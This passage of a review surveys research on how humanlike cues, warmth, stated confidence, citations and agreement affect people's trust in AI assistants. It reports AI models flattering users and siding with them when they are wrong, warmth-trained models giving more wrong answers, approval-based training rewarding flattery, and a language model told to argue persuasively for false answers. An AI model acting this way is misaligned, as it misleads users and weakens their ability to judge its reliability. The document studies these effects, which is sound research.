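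| Quality varied | Rise in how human the chatbot seemed | Rise in trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence** | No detectable effect | 1.97 |
| **Warmth** | 1.02 | 0.54 |
| **Cognitive empathy** | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| **Affective empathy** | 0.46 | No detectable effect |

Competence mattered by far the most for trust, but it did not make the chatbot seem more human. Affective empathy made it seem more human without raising trust. So seeming human is neither necessary nor sufficient for an increase in trust, and warmth may have raised trust for a reason other than making the chatbot seem human.

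One possible reason is that some social behaviour also makes a chatbot look capable. Participants rated the chatbot as more competent when it showed more warmth (by 0.44 points) or more cognitive empathy (by 0.74 points), but not when it showed more affective empathy. The result for cognitive empathy makes sense, because an assistant that works out what a user is worried about has understood the question better. The humanlike versions that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested did not seem more competent, and participants did not trust them more.

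Schimmelpfennig and colleagues go further and conclude that humanness raises trust only when people also see competence and a shared purpose. Kadambi and colleagues' results do not support the claim about competence. If competence were necessary, warmth should have raised trust more for a competent chatbot than for an incompetent one, but they found no sign of this. With only 58 people in that part of the experiment, they could have missed a modest difference.

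### Why the results differ

Some disagreement among studies is to be expected, because the average effect of humanlike design seems small. A 2025 meta-analysis by Klein of experiments on text chatbots, as summarised by Ferrario and colleagues, found that humanlike cues had a small positive effect on a mix of responses that included liking, rapport, trust and behaviour. The size of the effect depended on the type of cue, the task and how structured the conversation was.

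The experiment in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) helps narrow down the explanations because it measured both stated trust and decisions. The researchers told 407 people in Britain about a fictional city that needed flood barriers. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve the budget. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated. Some talked to a warm version that praised their questions and used emojis, and some to a version that explained its points through their own job, studies or hobbies.

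Neither feature detectably changed trust or decisions. In every group, between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. On its own, warmth even made the assistant slightly less persuasive, as measured by people's confidence in the experts. The four experiments compare as follows:

| Experiment | Versions each person met | Effect of humanlike cues on stated trust | Effect on behaviour |
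|---|---|---|---|
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | 1 | None overall | None on money entrusted |
| Reani and colleagues | 1 | None detected | Not measured |
| Yazan and colleagues | 1 | None detected | None detected on decisions |
| Kadambi and colleagues | 9 | Higher with warmth and cognitive empathy | Not measured |

Making an assistant more humanlike may affect what people say about it more than what they do with it. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* offers a reason to expect this. A humanlike appearance may improve people's ratings of a system, but it should not change how well they use its advice, because it gives them no information about when the system will be right. The results of a thesis, *Do not fear your robot overlords*, are consistent with that explanation. Participants watched a video of a crime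 and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly prepared by a robot. The statement misled them to the same extent whether the robot looked human, mechanical or something in between.

But the way researchers measured trust cannot be the main reason Kadambi and colleagues found a rise, because humanlike cues left even stated trust unchanged in the first three experiments in the table.

The topic of conversation does not explain it well either. Kadambi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss biology, American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships with a chatbot. Personal topics made the chatbot seem more human than factual ones did, but trust was about the same. None of the topics involved a serious risk, so trust could still differ in a medical emergency.

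Repeated comparison is a better explanation. People who try nine versions of a chatbot in a row will notice when one is friendlier than the last and may feel that their ratings should reflect it, while people who try only one version have nothing to compare it with. Comparing ratings from the same person also removes differences between people, which makes small effects easier to detect. Most users see only one version of an assistant at a time, so they have no such comparison to make unless an update suddenly changes its manner.

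The range of behaviour tested probably also matters. In Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, nearly all of the gain from warmth and cognitive empathy came from raising them from the lowest level to medium, and going from medium to maximal added nothing detectable. Commercial assistants are already well above that lowest level. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the neutral assistant's warmth at 4.49 out of 7, above the midpoint, even without praise or emojis. Every version that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested used a model that was already good at conversation. Coldness might therefore reduce trust even if extra friendliness adds little to an assistant that is already friendly.

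No experiment has separated these two explanations. Researchers could do so by giving each person only one assistant, either very cold or moderately warm. If trust still differed between the two groups, repeated comparison could not be the only explanation.

In all four experiments people knew they were dealing with AI, which may also limit what a warm manner can do. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues had 492 people take part in written conversations designed to make strangers feel close (*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, 2026). In emotional conversations, AI created more closeness than human partners, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. This suggests that people respond to who they think is writing as well as to the words, though closeness is not the same as trust.

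### Voices and bodies

A voice is one of the strongest humanlike cues. Haresamudram's studies compared chatbots, voice assistants and robots, mostly by showing people videos of them. Voice strongly influenced how human an assistant seemed, but trust depended more on whether the assistant completed its task. Like other video studies, these mainly measure first impressions.

Other research on voice and trust is mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which a mismatch between an assistant's voice and appearance did not affect trusting behaviour. In a study of people who already used voice assistants, those who saw their assistant as more human trusted its integrity more. The second result is a correlation, and the study may have missed people who stopped using voice assistants because they distrusted them.

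Voice may have a clearer effect on attachment. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people used a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The form of interaction influenced how emotionally dependent they became. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start also tended to become more dependent, so trust may cause attachment as well as result from it.

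A humanlike body seems to matter less than sociable behaviour. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which people made simulated life-or-death decisions with advice from a robot, physically present or on a screen. The advice was random, and the robots had introduced themselves as fallible, but participants often changed their minds when a robot disagreed. Sociable behaviour modestly increased this trust, largely regardless of whether the robot had a humanlike body. The increase was small compared with how much participants deferred to the random advice overall.

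Trust in a robot's competence (cognitive trust) may also form faster than trust in its goodwill (affective trust). Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026), in *What's on your mind?*, had 40 people hold three spoken conversations with a robot about their personal concerns, using a pack of divination cards. Cognitive trust appeared early, while affective trust grew over the three conversations. Both were higher for a robot with lively facial expressions, warm language and a memory of earlier topics than for one with a neutral face and a distant tone. The sociable robot had all these features at once, so the experiment cannot show which of them raised trust, and memory may well have mattered more than facial expressions.

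### Weeks instead of minutes

Short experiments could miss effects that depend on a relationship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that people need about a week of regular use to form a relationship with a chatbot. *The User-In-Context Framework* mentions an interview study by Skjuve and colleagues in which users' trust in their companions deepened over time. That study had no comparison group, so the increase could have come from experience with the product or from disappointed users leaving.

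*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem over a shorter period. Sixty people adjusted a chatbot's personality with sliders while they talked to it, and they reported more trust afterwards. Their trust may have risen because they chose the personality, or because they spent an hour practising with a capable chatbot.

The best evidence on longer relationships is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot had five versions, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Versions at the relationship-seeking end joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the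 user. The researchers created the five versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal calculations and varying its strength, which gave them finer control than written instructions would have.

After four weeks, people who used relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool than people who used relationship-avoiding versions, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They also scored 10 points higher on feeling understood and 6 points higher on sadness when the conversations ended. But they did not find the chatbot more helpful. The difference was 0.2 points, well within chance, and stayed negligible throughout the month.

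Kirk and colleagues did not measure trust directly. Their closest measure to performance trust was helpfulness, and feeling understood has something in common with moral trust. They also asked about reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot, acting on its advice and using its information. Relationship-seeking versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points, and this was self-reported rather than observed. Users can apparently come to see a chatbot as much more of a friend without finding it more useful or relying on it much more.

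Liking and attachment peaked when the assistant showed a moderate level of humanlike, relationship-seeking behaviour, and fell in the most extreme version, perhaps because people dislike a machine that claims to have life experiences. In the first session, people rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth the difference was only 4 points. A single-session experiment would have overestimated how much people go on enjoying this behaviour, and could not have shown how attached they become.

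The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics. The first group reported 8.6 points more reliance than the politics group, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. The gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, even though the first group found their conversations less helpful.

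## How do confident, warm or flattering answers change trust?

People who cannot check an answer often judge it by how it is written. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) uses the term "trustworthiness cues" for features that people use to judge whether to trust a system, such as an assured tone. The paper draws on earlier research about websites, which found that people rely on rules of thumb when they lack the time, motivation or knowledge to examine content closely. When 2,500 people judged websites in one survey, they mentioned the look of the design more often than any other cue.

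Relying on a cue makes sense if it tracks accuracy, meaning it appears in a larger share of right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 questions about medicines correctly, and says it is unsure about 10 of the 95 right answers and 3 of the 5 wrong ones. Then 3 of the 13 answers with a warning are wrong (23 per cent), compared with 2 of the other 87 (about 2 per cent), so a user would know which answers to check first.

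### Stated confidence

How confident an answer sounds strongly affects whether people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested this in a simulated trivia task by varying the phrase that began each answer. People relied on 4 per cent of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 per cent of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96 per cent of those that began "I am certain it's". They also relied on 68 per cent of answers that began with a plain "I would answer it's", so people often relied on answers that made no claim of certainty.

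Hedging can also make people more accurate. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less and gave more accurate answers. But Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, point out that people with the AI system still did worse overall than people without it.

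Hedging helps users tell good answers from bad ones only if the assistant hedges more when its answer is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether chatbots' usual wording does this. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which is a fairly good guide to whether the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers and explanations from three models, asked how likely each answer was to be right, and compared these estimates with the models' probabilities.

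The researchers first compared the calibration of people's estimates with that of the models' probabilities. They grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. If people were 90 per cent sure of a group of answers and 60 per cent were right, the gap was 30 points. The gaps were larger for people's estimates than for the models' probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy.

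The second comparison was of discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score for the model's own probabilities | Score for people reading its explanations |
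|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| **PaLM 2** | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the answers conveyed little of it to readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better than others at judging the answers.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer detailed explanations, so training may favour explanations that are too convincing. A model may also choose an answer first and then produce whatever explanation best fits it, as people sometimes do when they defend a decision.

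In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved. Participants' own answers did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. When people rejected a model's answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to the same questions were right 39 per cent of the time. The woman with the headache could gain more than the participants from an honest warning, since she could ring a pharmacist.

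The size of the overestimate probably does not carry over to everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time. People who were used to chatbots getting easier questions right might reasonably have expected better accuracy. That would explain why their confidence was too high, but not why they were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

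### Length and polish

The same experiments varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were most confident in replies with long explanations and least confident in those with none. But longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score on this measure, called discrimination, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

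Longer answers are sometimes slightly more likely to be right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that each additional 100 characters in a chatbot's answer was associated with an error rate 0.32 percentage points lower. By that estimate, an answer 500 characters longer would be only 1.6 percentage points less likely to be wrong, which is a poor reason to prefer it.

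Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, because a chatbot can write just as clearly when it is wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite a study in which people who mainly used a chatbot were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several participants said the chatbot was more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense".

### Citations

A citation can be better evidence than tone or length because the user can check it. But it can mislead if the source does not exist, does not say what the chatbot claims, or is itself wrong. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented.

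Chatbots often appeal to authority without giving a source that users can open. In Biswas and Lin's collection, 31.9 per cent of the answers with checkable claims referred to research, reports, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33 per cent contained a written web address. Saved conversations do not always preserve links, so users may have seen more sources than the records contain.

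Biswas and Lin cite one experiment in which access to sources seemed to help people spot wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when they did little to support the claim. Both results make sense if some people read the sources and others are reassured just by seeing them.

Evidence from Yazan and colleagues suggests that few people open the links a chatbot provides. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that supplied working links with its answers. Participants could also use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Eighty-two people consulted pages other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. The chatbot's links accounted for only 1 per cent of visits to these pages. Those who checked mostly ran their own searches, which may be wiser than choosing from a chatbot's list of sources. But a misleading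 citation could then reassure many people without anyone opening it.

Liao and Sundar argue that developers should use "expensive" cues, which are harder to fake because they take money or effort to produce. Any company can write "research shows", but one with a poor product would have trouble getting good results from independent tests.

### Conversational delivery

Sundar and Maggie Liao (not Q. Vera Liao, his 2022 co-author) tested whether belief in false health information depends on whether a chatbot presents it as a reply in a conversation or as a plain statement. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list, received a wrong answer in a more or less conversational style, and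 rated how credible the chatbot was.

People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The conversational style weakened what the researchers call the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. Sundar adds that a conversational reply seems tailored to the person's question.

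The experiment also tested ways to make people more sceptical. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second group could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, and a third had to click it before continuing. A fourth group had no way to check. The warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had a choice clicked it.

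People who choose to check an answer may already doubt it, so comparing them with people who do not check could exaggerate the benefit of the button. The compulsory button is a fairer test because it removes that choice. A more basic limitation is that every answer was wrong, so any feature that made people more suspicious would have looked helpful, even if it made them reject good advice just as often. The experiment therefore shows that people gave a chatty chatbot too much credit for false answers, but not whether checking helped them tell false answers from true ones.

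### Warmth

A friendly manner often doesn't raise overall trust in an assistant, but it might still affect what people do when an answer is wrong. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a neutral chatbot and the other half a warm one. The warm chatbot gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to discuss the topic further. Each participant received three right answers and three wrong ones.

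Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were about twice as high for the warm version, after adjusting for other differences (*p* = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues think that friendliness subconsciously makes people favour the chatbot when they find conflicting information. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's manner when they explained their decisions, and four of them saw it as a fault.

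This result calls for caution because the estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right, although that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Warmth may therefore have made people slightly more agreeable in general, rather than more likely to accept errors in particular. Warmth also had no detectable effect on how many questions people answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong.

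Evidence is stronger on how warmth affects the assistant itself. Ibrahim and colleagues further trained five language models to be warmer. The training data was 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendlier style with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. They then asked the original and warm models the same questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

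The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions, and their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medicine and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages. According to a summary from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, most models say that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm model might call this idea "an interesting response".

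The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user said:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief about the answer | 11.0 |

This pattern is worrying for companion apps, whose users often talk about being sad. Models may have learned it partly from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

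Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models made about as many mistakes as the originals, or fewer. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge, so a developer who ran only such tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects.

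No users took part, so the experiment measured the model's reliability, not people's trust in it. Commercial developers may use more careful methods that keep a model warm and accurate. But if a company used the simple method Ibrahim and colleagues tested, a warm answer about warfarin would be more likely to be wrong than a neutral one.

### Agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An assistant may accept a false claim, such as "London is the capital of France." It may also approve of the user's conduct, which is harder to detect because there is often no fact to check it against. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you," the assistant is both disagreeing with the user and flattering them.

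Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured this second kind of sycophancy in 11 language models. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, selecting only posts where the community had decided that the writer was. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a post by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

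The researchers selected only posts that the community had condemned, so a model could err only by being too lenient. Some of the 51 per cent could be ordinary disagreement about hard cases. But the models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of potentially harmful actions, including lying and forging a signature. They also approved more often than human advisers did on general requests for advice, where people had not already condemned the action.

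Cheng and colleagues then tested how agreement affects people, in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts where the Reddit community had found the person at fault, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The first also varied whether the reply was warm or machinelike, and the second whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. The table gives the effect of an approving reply, compared with a disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale:

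| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated author varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to apologise or make amends** | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| **Performance trust** | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| **Moral trust** | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
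| **Willingness to use the adviser again** | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the approving adviser's ability and honesty more, and were more willing to return to it. They were also less willing to repair their relationship with the other person in the conflict. When participants wrote to that person, 75 per cent of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received an approving one. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair", apparently because they took agreement as a sign of good judgement.

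The flattering replies influenced people's view of the conflict about as much whether the tone was warm or neutral. People who thought an AI system had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced both groups to a similar degree. A warning that "this is an AI" may therefore lower trust without reducing the effect of flattery.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in trust may come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying praise. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so the disapproving chatbot may have been unfair to some participants, who could have been reasonable in refusing to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because other people had already judged them, and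 the effects were larger in those conflicts.

Agreement is an especially risky cue for judging a chatbot's accuracy because it can work well for someone who is usually right. An expert can reasonably lose confidence in a chatbot that contradicts her on a point she knows well. But people often ask for advice because they might be wrong, and agreement from a chatbot that would agree either way gives them no information about whether they are right.

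### How training on approval rewards flattery

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on human feedback. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but if they prefer one that is pleasant but wrong, the model becomes more likely to give answers like it.

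Imagine 100 conversations, in 20 of which the user holds a false belief. Users approve of 90 per cent of answers that agree with them but only 50 per cent of answers that correct them. Two versions of a chatbot would then get these results:

| | Candid version | Agreeable version |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval when the user is right** | 72 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| **Approval when the user is wrong** | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
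| **Total approval** | 82 | 90 |
| **Correct answers** | 100 | 80 |

Training that rewards only approval would favour agreeable answers, although these are wrong whenever the user needs correcting. If users also trust chatbots more when they agree with them, as they did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, they will trust the chatbot more as it becomes less reliable. Users cannot easily correct this through their ratings, because people who hold a false belief do not know it is false. The company also has no strong commercial reason to intervene, since people are more willing to return to a chatbot that takes their side.

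Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, soon after its release, because the update had made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. Ibrahim and colleagues see the withdrawal as part of a wider problem with training a chatbot's personality. The episode also shows that a company can reverse such a change quickly once it is obvious enough for people to complain. People may not complain about milder flattery, because those it misleads are satisfied.

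Later models make fewer factual mistakes. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions that earlier chatbots had answered badly in their experiment, but newer ones could answer most of them, so the researchers had to write harder questions. As accuracy improves, a confident tone is justified more often, so the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured with older models may have shrunk. The 51 per cent figure for siding with people in the wrong also comes from the models that Cheng and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o, and is not an estimate for today's assistants.

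Better factual knowledge does not necessarily eliminate sycophancy, however. The larger models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm kept their scores on standard knowledge tests but agreed with more of their users' false beliefs. A newer model could likewise answer correctly when asked whether warfarin and ibuprofen are dangerous together, yet be too quick to reassure a woman who says she is in pain and sure that one tablet will be fine.

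## Do people learn from experience how far to trust?

A confident or flattering manner would do less harm if users soon learned which assistants give bad advice. Experiments suggest that they can if someone promptly tells them which answers were wrong. Without that feedback, users may keep trusting an assistant even after repeated bad advice. The main evidence comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, in which Cameron Jones and colleagues report four experiments on repeated conversations with an adviser.

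### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth at the same size is smoother. The questions were so hard that participants got only about half right, no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser by text and answered each one again.

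In most conversations the adviser was a language model, which the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. Over the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one for the right answer half the time. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then switched to its answer:

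| Experiment | Participants | Told the right answer each time? | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| **2** | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| **3** | 420 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| **3** | (same experiment) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| **4, language model** | 386 American adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
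| **4, human adviser** | (same experiment) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways. Experiment 3 removed this doubt by randomly assigning who received feedback. The adviser also had a harder task, because it had to talk people out of a right answer that they were, on average, 95 per cent sure of. People who received feedback learned to resist the unhelpful adviser. Among those who didn't, the unhelpful adviser did slightly better than the helpful one, though the difference could have been due to chance.

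In Experiment 3, half the participants saw only a message naming an answer, with no conversation. When given feedback, they followed this hint 25 per cent of the time if earlier hints had been right and 6 per cent if earlier hints had been wrong. People may therefore learn about a chatbot much as they learn about a thermometer, by noticing whether it is right. Conversation made the advice more persuasive overall, but Jones and colleagues found no firm evidence that it made people learn more from the adviser's record.

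In Experiment 4, some participants acted as advisers under the same instructions as the model. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83 per cent of the time and with human advisers 65 per cent. A good record raised agreement only for the model. One likely reason is that the human advisers often could not explain why their assigned answer was right. Even when they argued for the correct answer, 35 per cent of their conversations contained a false statement, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", compared with 5 per cent for the model. These advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, so the result does not mean that people would follow a chatbot over an expert.

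### Why trust falls more easily than it rises

In Experiment 4, participants went with the language model's answer in 83 per cent of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record. After four right answers the figure was 90 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors.

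Their comparison slightly understates how much trust can grow. Most of the claims in the first conversations were true, which made them easier to defend, but only half of the claims in the last conversations were true. Among conversations with an equal mix of true and false claims, a perfect record raised the model's success from 74 to 90 per cent, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

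An ideal learner who began with a high opinion of an assistant would show a similar pattern. Suppose a user expects it to be right 80 per cent of the time, and gives that opinion as much weight as ten answers she has checked herself. After she sees *c* correct answers and *f* false ones, her new estimate should be:

expected accuracy = (10 × 0.8 + *c*) / (10 + *c* + *f*)

One correct answer raises her estimate from 80 to about 82 per cent, while one false answer lowers it to about 73. After four false answers in a row it is still 57 per cent, so she could reasonably follow the assistant on a question she knows nothing about.

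*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compared real users with a formula of this kind. In its data, 240 people worked through 30 questions with an AI system, learned after each one whether the system had been right, and restated how accurate they expected it to be. On average, their estimates moved about half as far as the formula implied. But 67 per cent of the time the estimate did not move, and when it did, it moved nearly as far as the formula implied. Some people may have ignored the evidence, while others may have changed their minds by a point or two but given the same rounded number, as the user above might after one correct answer.

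### Noticing errors but following the advice

People can suspect that an adviser is often wrong and still follow it. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, participants rated on a seven-point scale how often the adviser had been wrong. The unhelpful adviser averaged 4.0 and the helpful one 3.0, yet both were about equally persuasive. Feedback did not fully prevent this. Participants in Experiment 1, who did receive feedback, rated the unhelpful adviser as unreliable but still followed it on most of the final questions.

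Part of the explanation is that people can spot errors only where they already know something. Jones and colleagues estimate that, for someone 90 per cent sure of an answer, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood. The advantage was only about 1 point for someone 50 per cent sure. Participants could therefore reject false claims on familiar questions without feeling sure enough to dismiss the adviser altogether. In the first two experiments, the last question was one of those they knew least about, so they had little knowledge with which to challenge a fluent argument.

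Their hesitation was partly justified, because 45 per cent of the answers people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. People who judged an adviser by their own firm beliefs would often have underrated a good one. Jones and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may have resulted from the behaviour, because participants who had rejected some advice may have concluded afterwards that the adviser was often wrong.

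People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, though it was not randomly assigned and so may not have caused that success.

Participants also could not tell whether the adviser was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. A record of right and wrong answers shows how often an adviser fails, but not the reason. On a seven-point scale, those who had the unhelpful adviser in Experiment 1 rated honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) almost the same.

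The reason affects what a user should do next. An assistant that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be a good guide to grammar. One that serves somebody else's interests needs watching wherever those interests differ from the user's, however good its record. For example, a shopping assistant that steers customers towards certain brands could still answer every question about delivery times correctly. In Everett and colleagues' terms, its record would support performance trust but give little basis for moral trust.

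### How people judge human advisers without feedback

Earlier research was more encouraging. In a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger, cited by Jones and colleagues, people guessed the dates of historical events and saw another person's estimates. They learned which advisers were better even though nobody told them the right dates. An adviser who dated the American constitution to 1450 clearly knew little, and one who gave a range of nine centuries was admitting as much. A choice between two answers offers fewer such clues, and a chatbot can make a poor answer sound plausible by explaining it well.

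Agreement is another clue to an adviser's accuracy, as Pescetelli and Yeung found in 2021. Suppose a user is right on 70 per cent of two-answer questions, and her errors are unrelated to her adviser's. An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time will agree with her on 66 per cent of questions (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), while one who is right 60 per cent of the time will agree on 54 per cent. She can therefore identify the better adviser without knowing any of the answers. If she is right only half the time, every adviser will agree with her on half the questions, so she can't use agreement to tell them apart.

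Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. In the first four conversations, participants started out wrong on half the questions, and every adviser agreed with them exactly half the time. People might therefore still be able to recognise a bad assistant without feedback sometimes, when the clue is present. But a chatbot that tends to agree with everyone would also make the clue useless.

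The experiments differ from ordinary use in other ways. Commercial assistants are not normally told to argue for an answer regardless of whether it is true. Three of the four experiments recruited psychology students at one American university. Nobody earned money for being right, and the five conversations took place in a single session. In Experiment 1, each conversation lasted little more than a minute.

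Persuasion is also an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone may be convinced by the argument for an answer without relying on the adviser. The hints in Experiment 3 came without arguments, and people who received no feedback followed them only 16 to 19 per cent of the time. Much of the apparent reliance in the conversations may therefore have been a response to the arguments.

### When does life supply the feedback?

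Outside the laboratory, feedback may come late, depend on many other causes, or never arrive. Kinds of advice differ in how soon users find out whether it was good, and how clearly:

| Advice | When the user finds out | How clear the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Directions to a shop, or a spreadsheet formula that produces an error message | Within seconds or hours | Clear |
| Computer code with a hidden fault, or a translation into a language the user cannot read | When someone checks it or something goes wrong | Usually clear once found |
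| A job application or a business decision | After weeks or months | Unclear, because much else affects the outcome |
| A diet or an investment | After months or years | Unclear, and partly a matter of luck |
| A quarrel with a friend, or a historical or political dispute | Possibly never | Rarely decisive |

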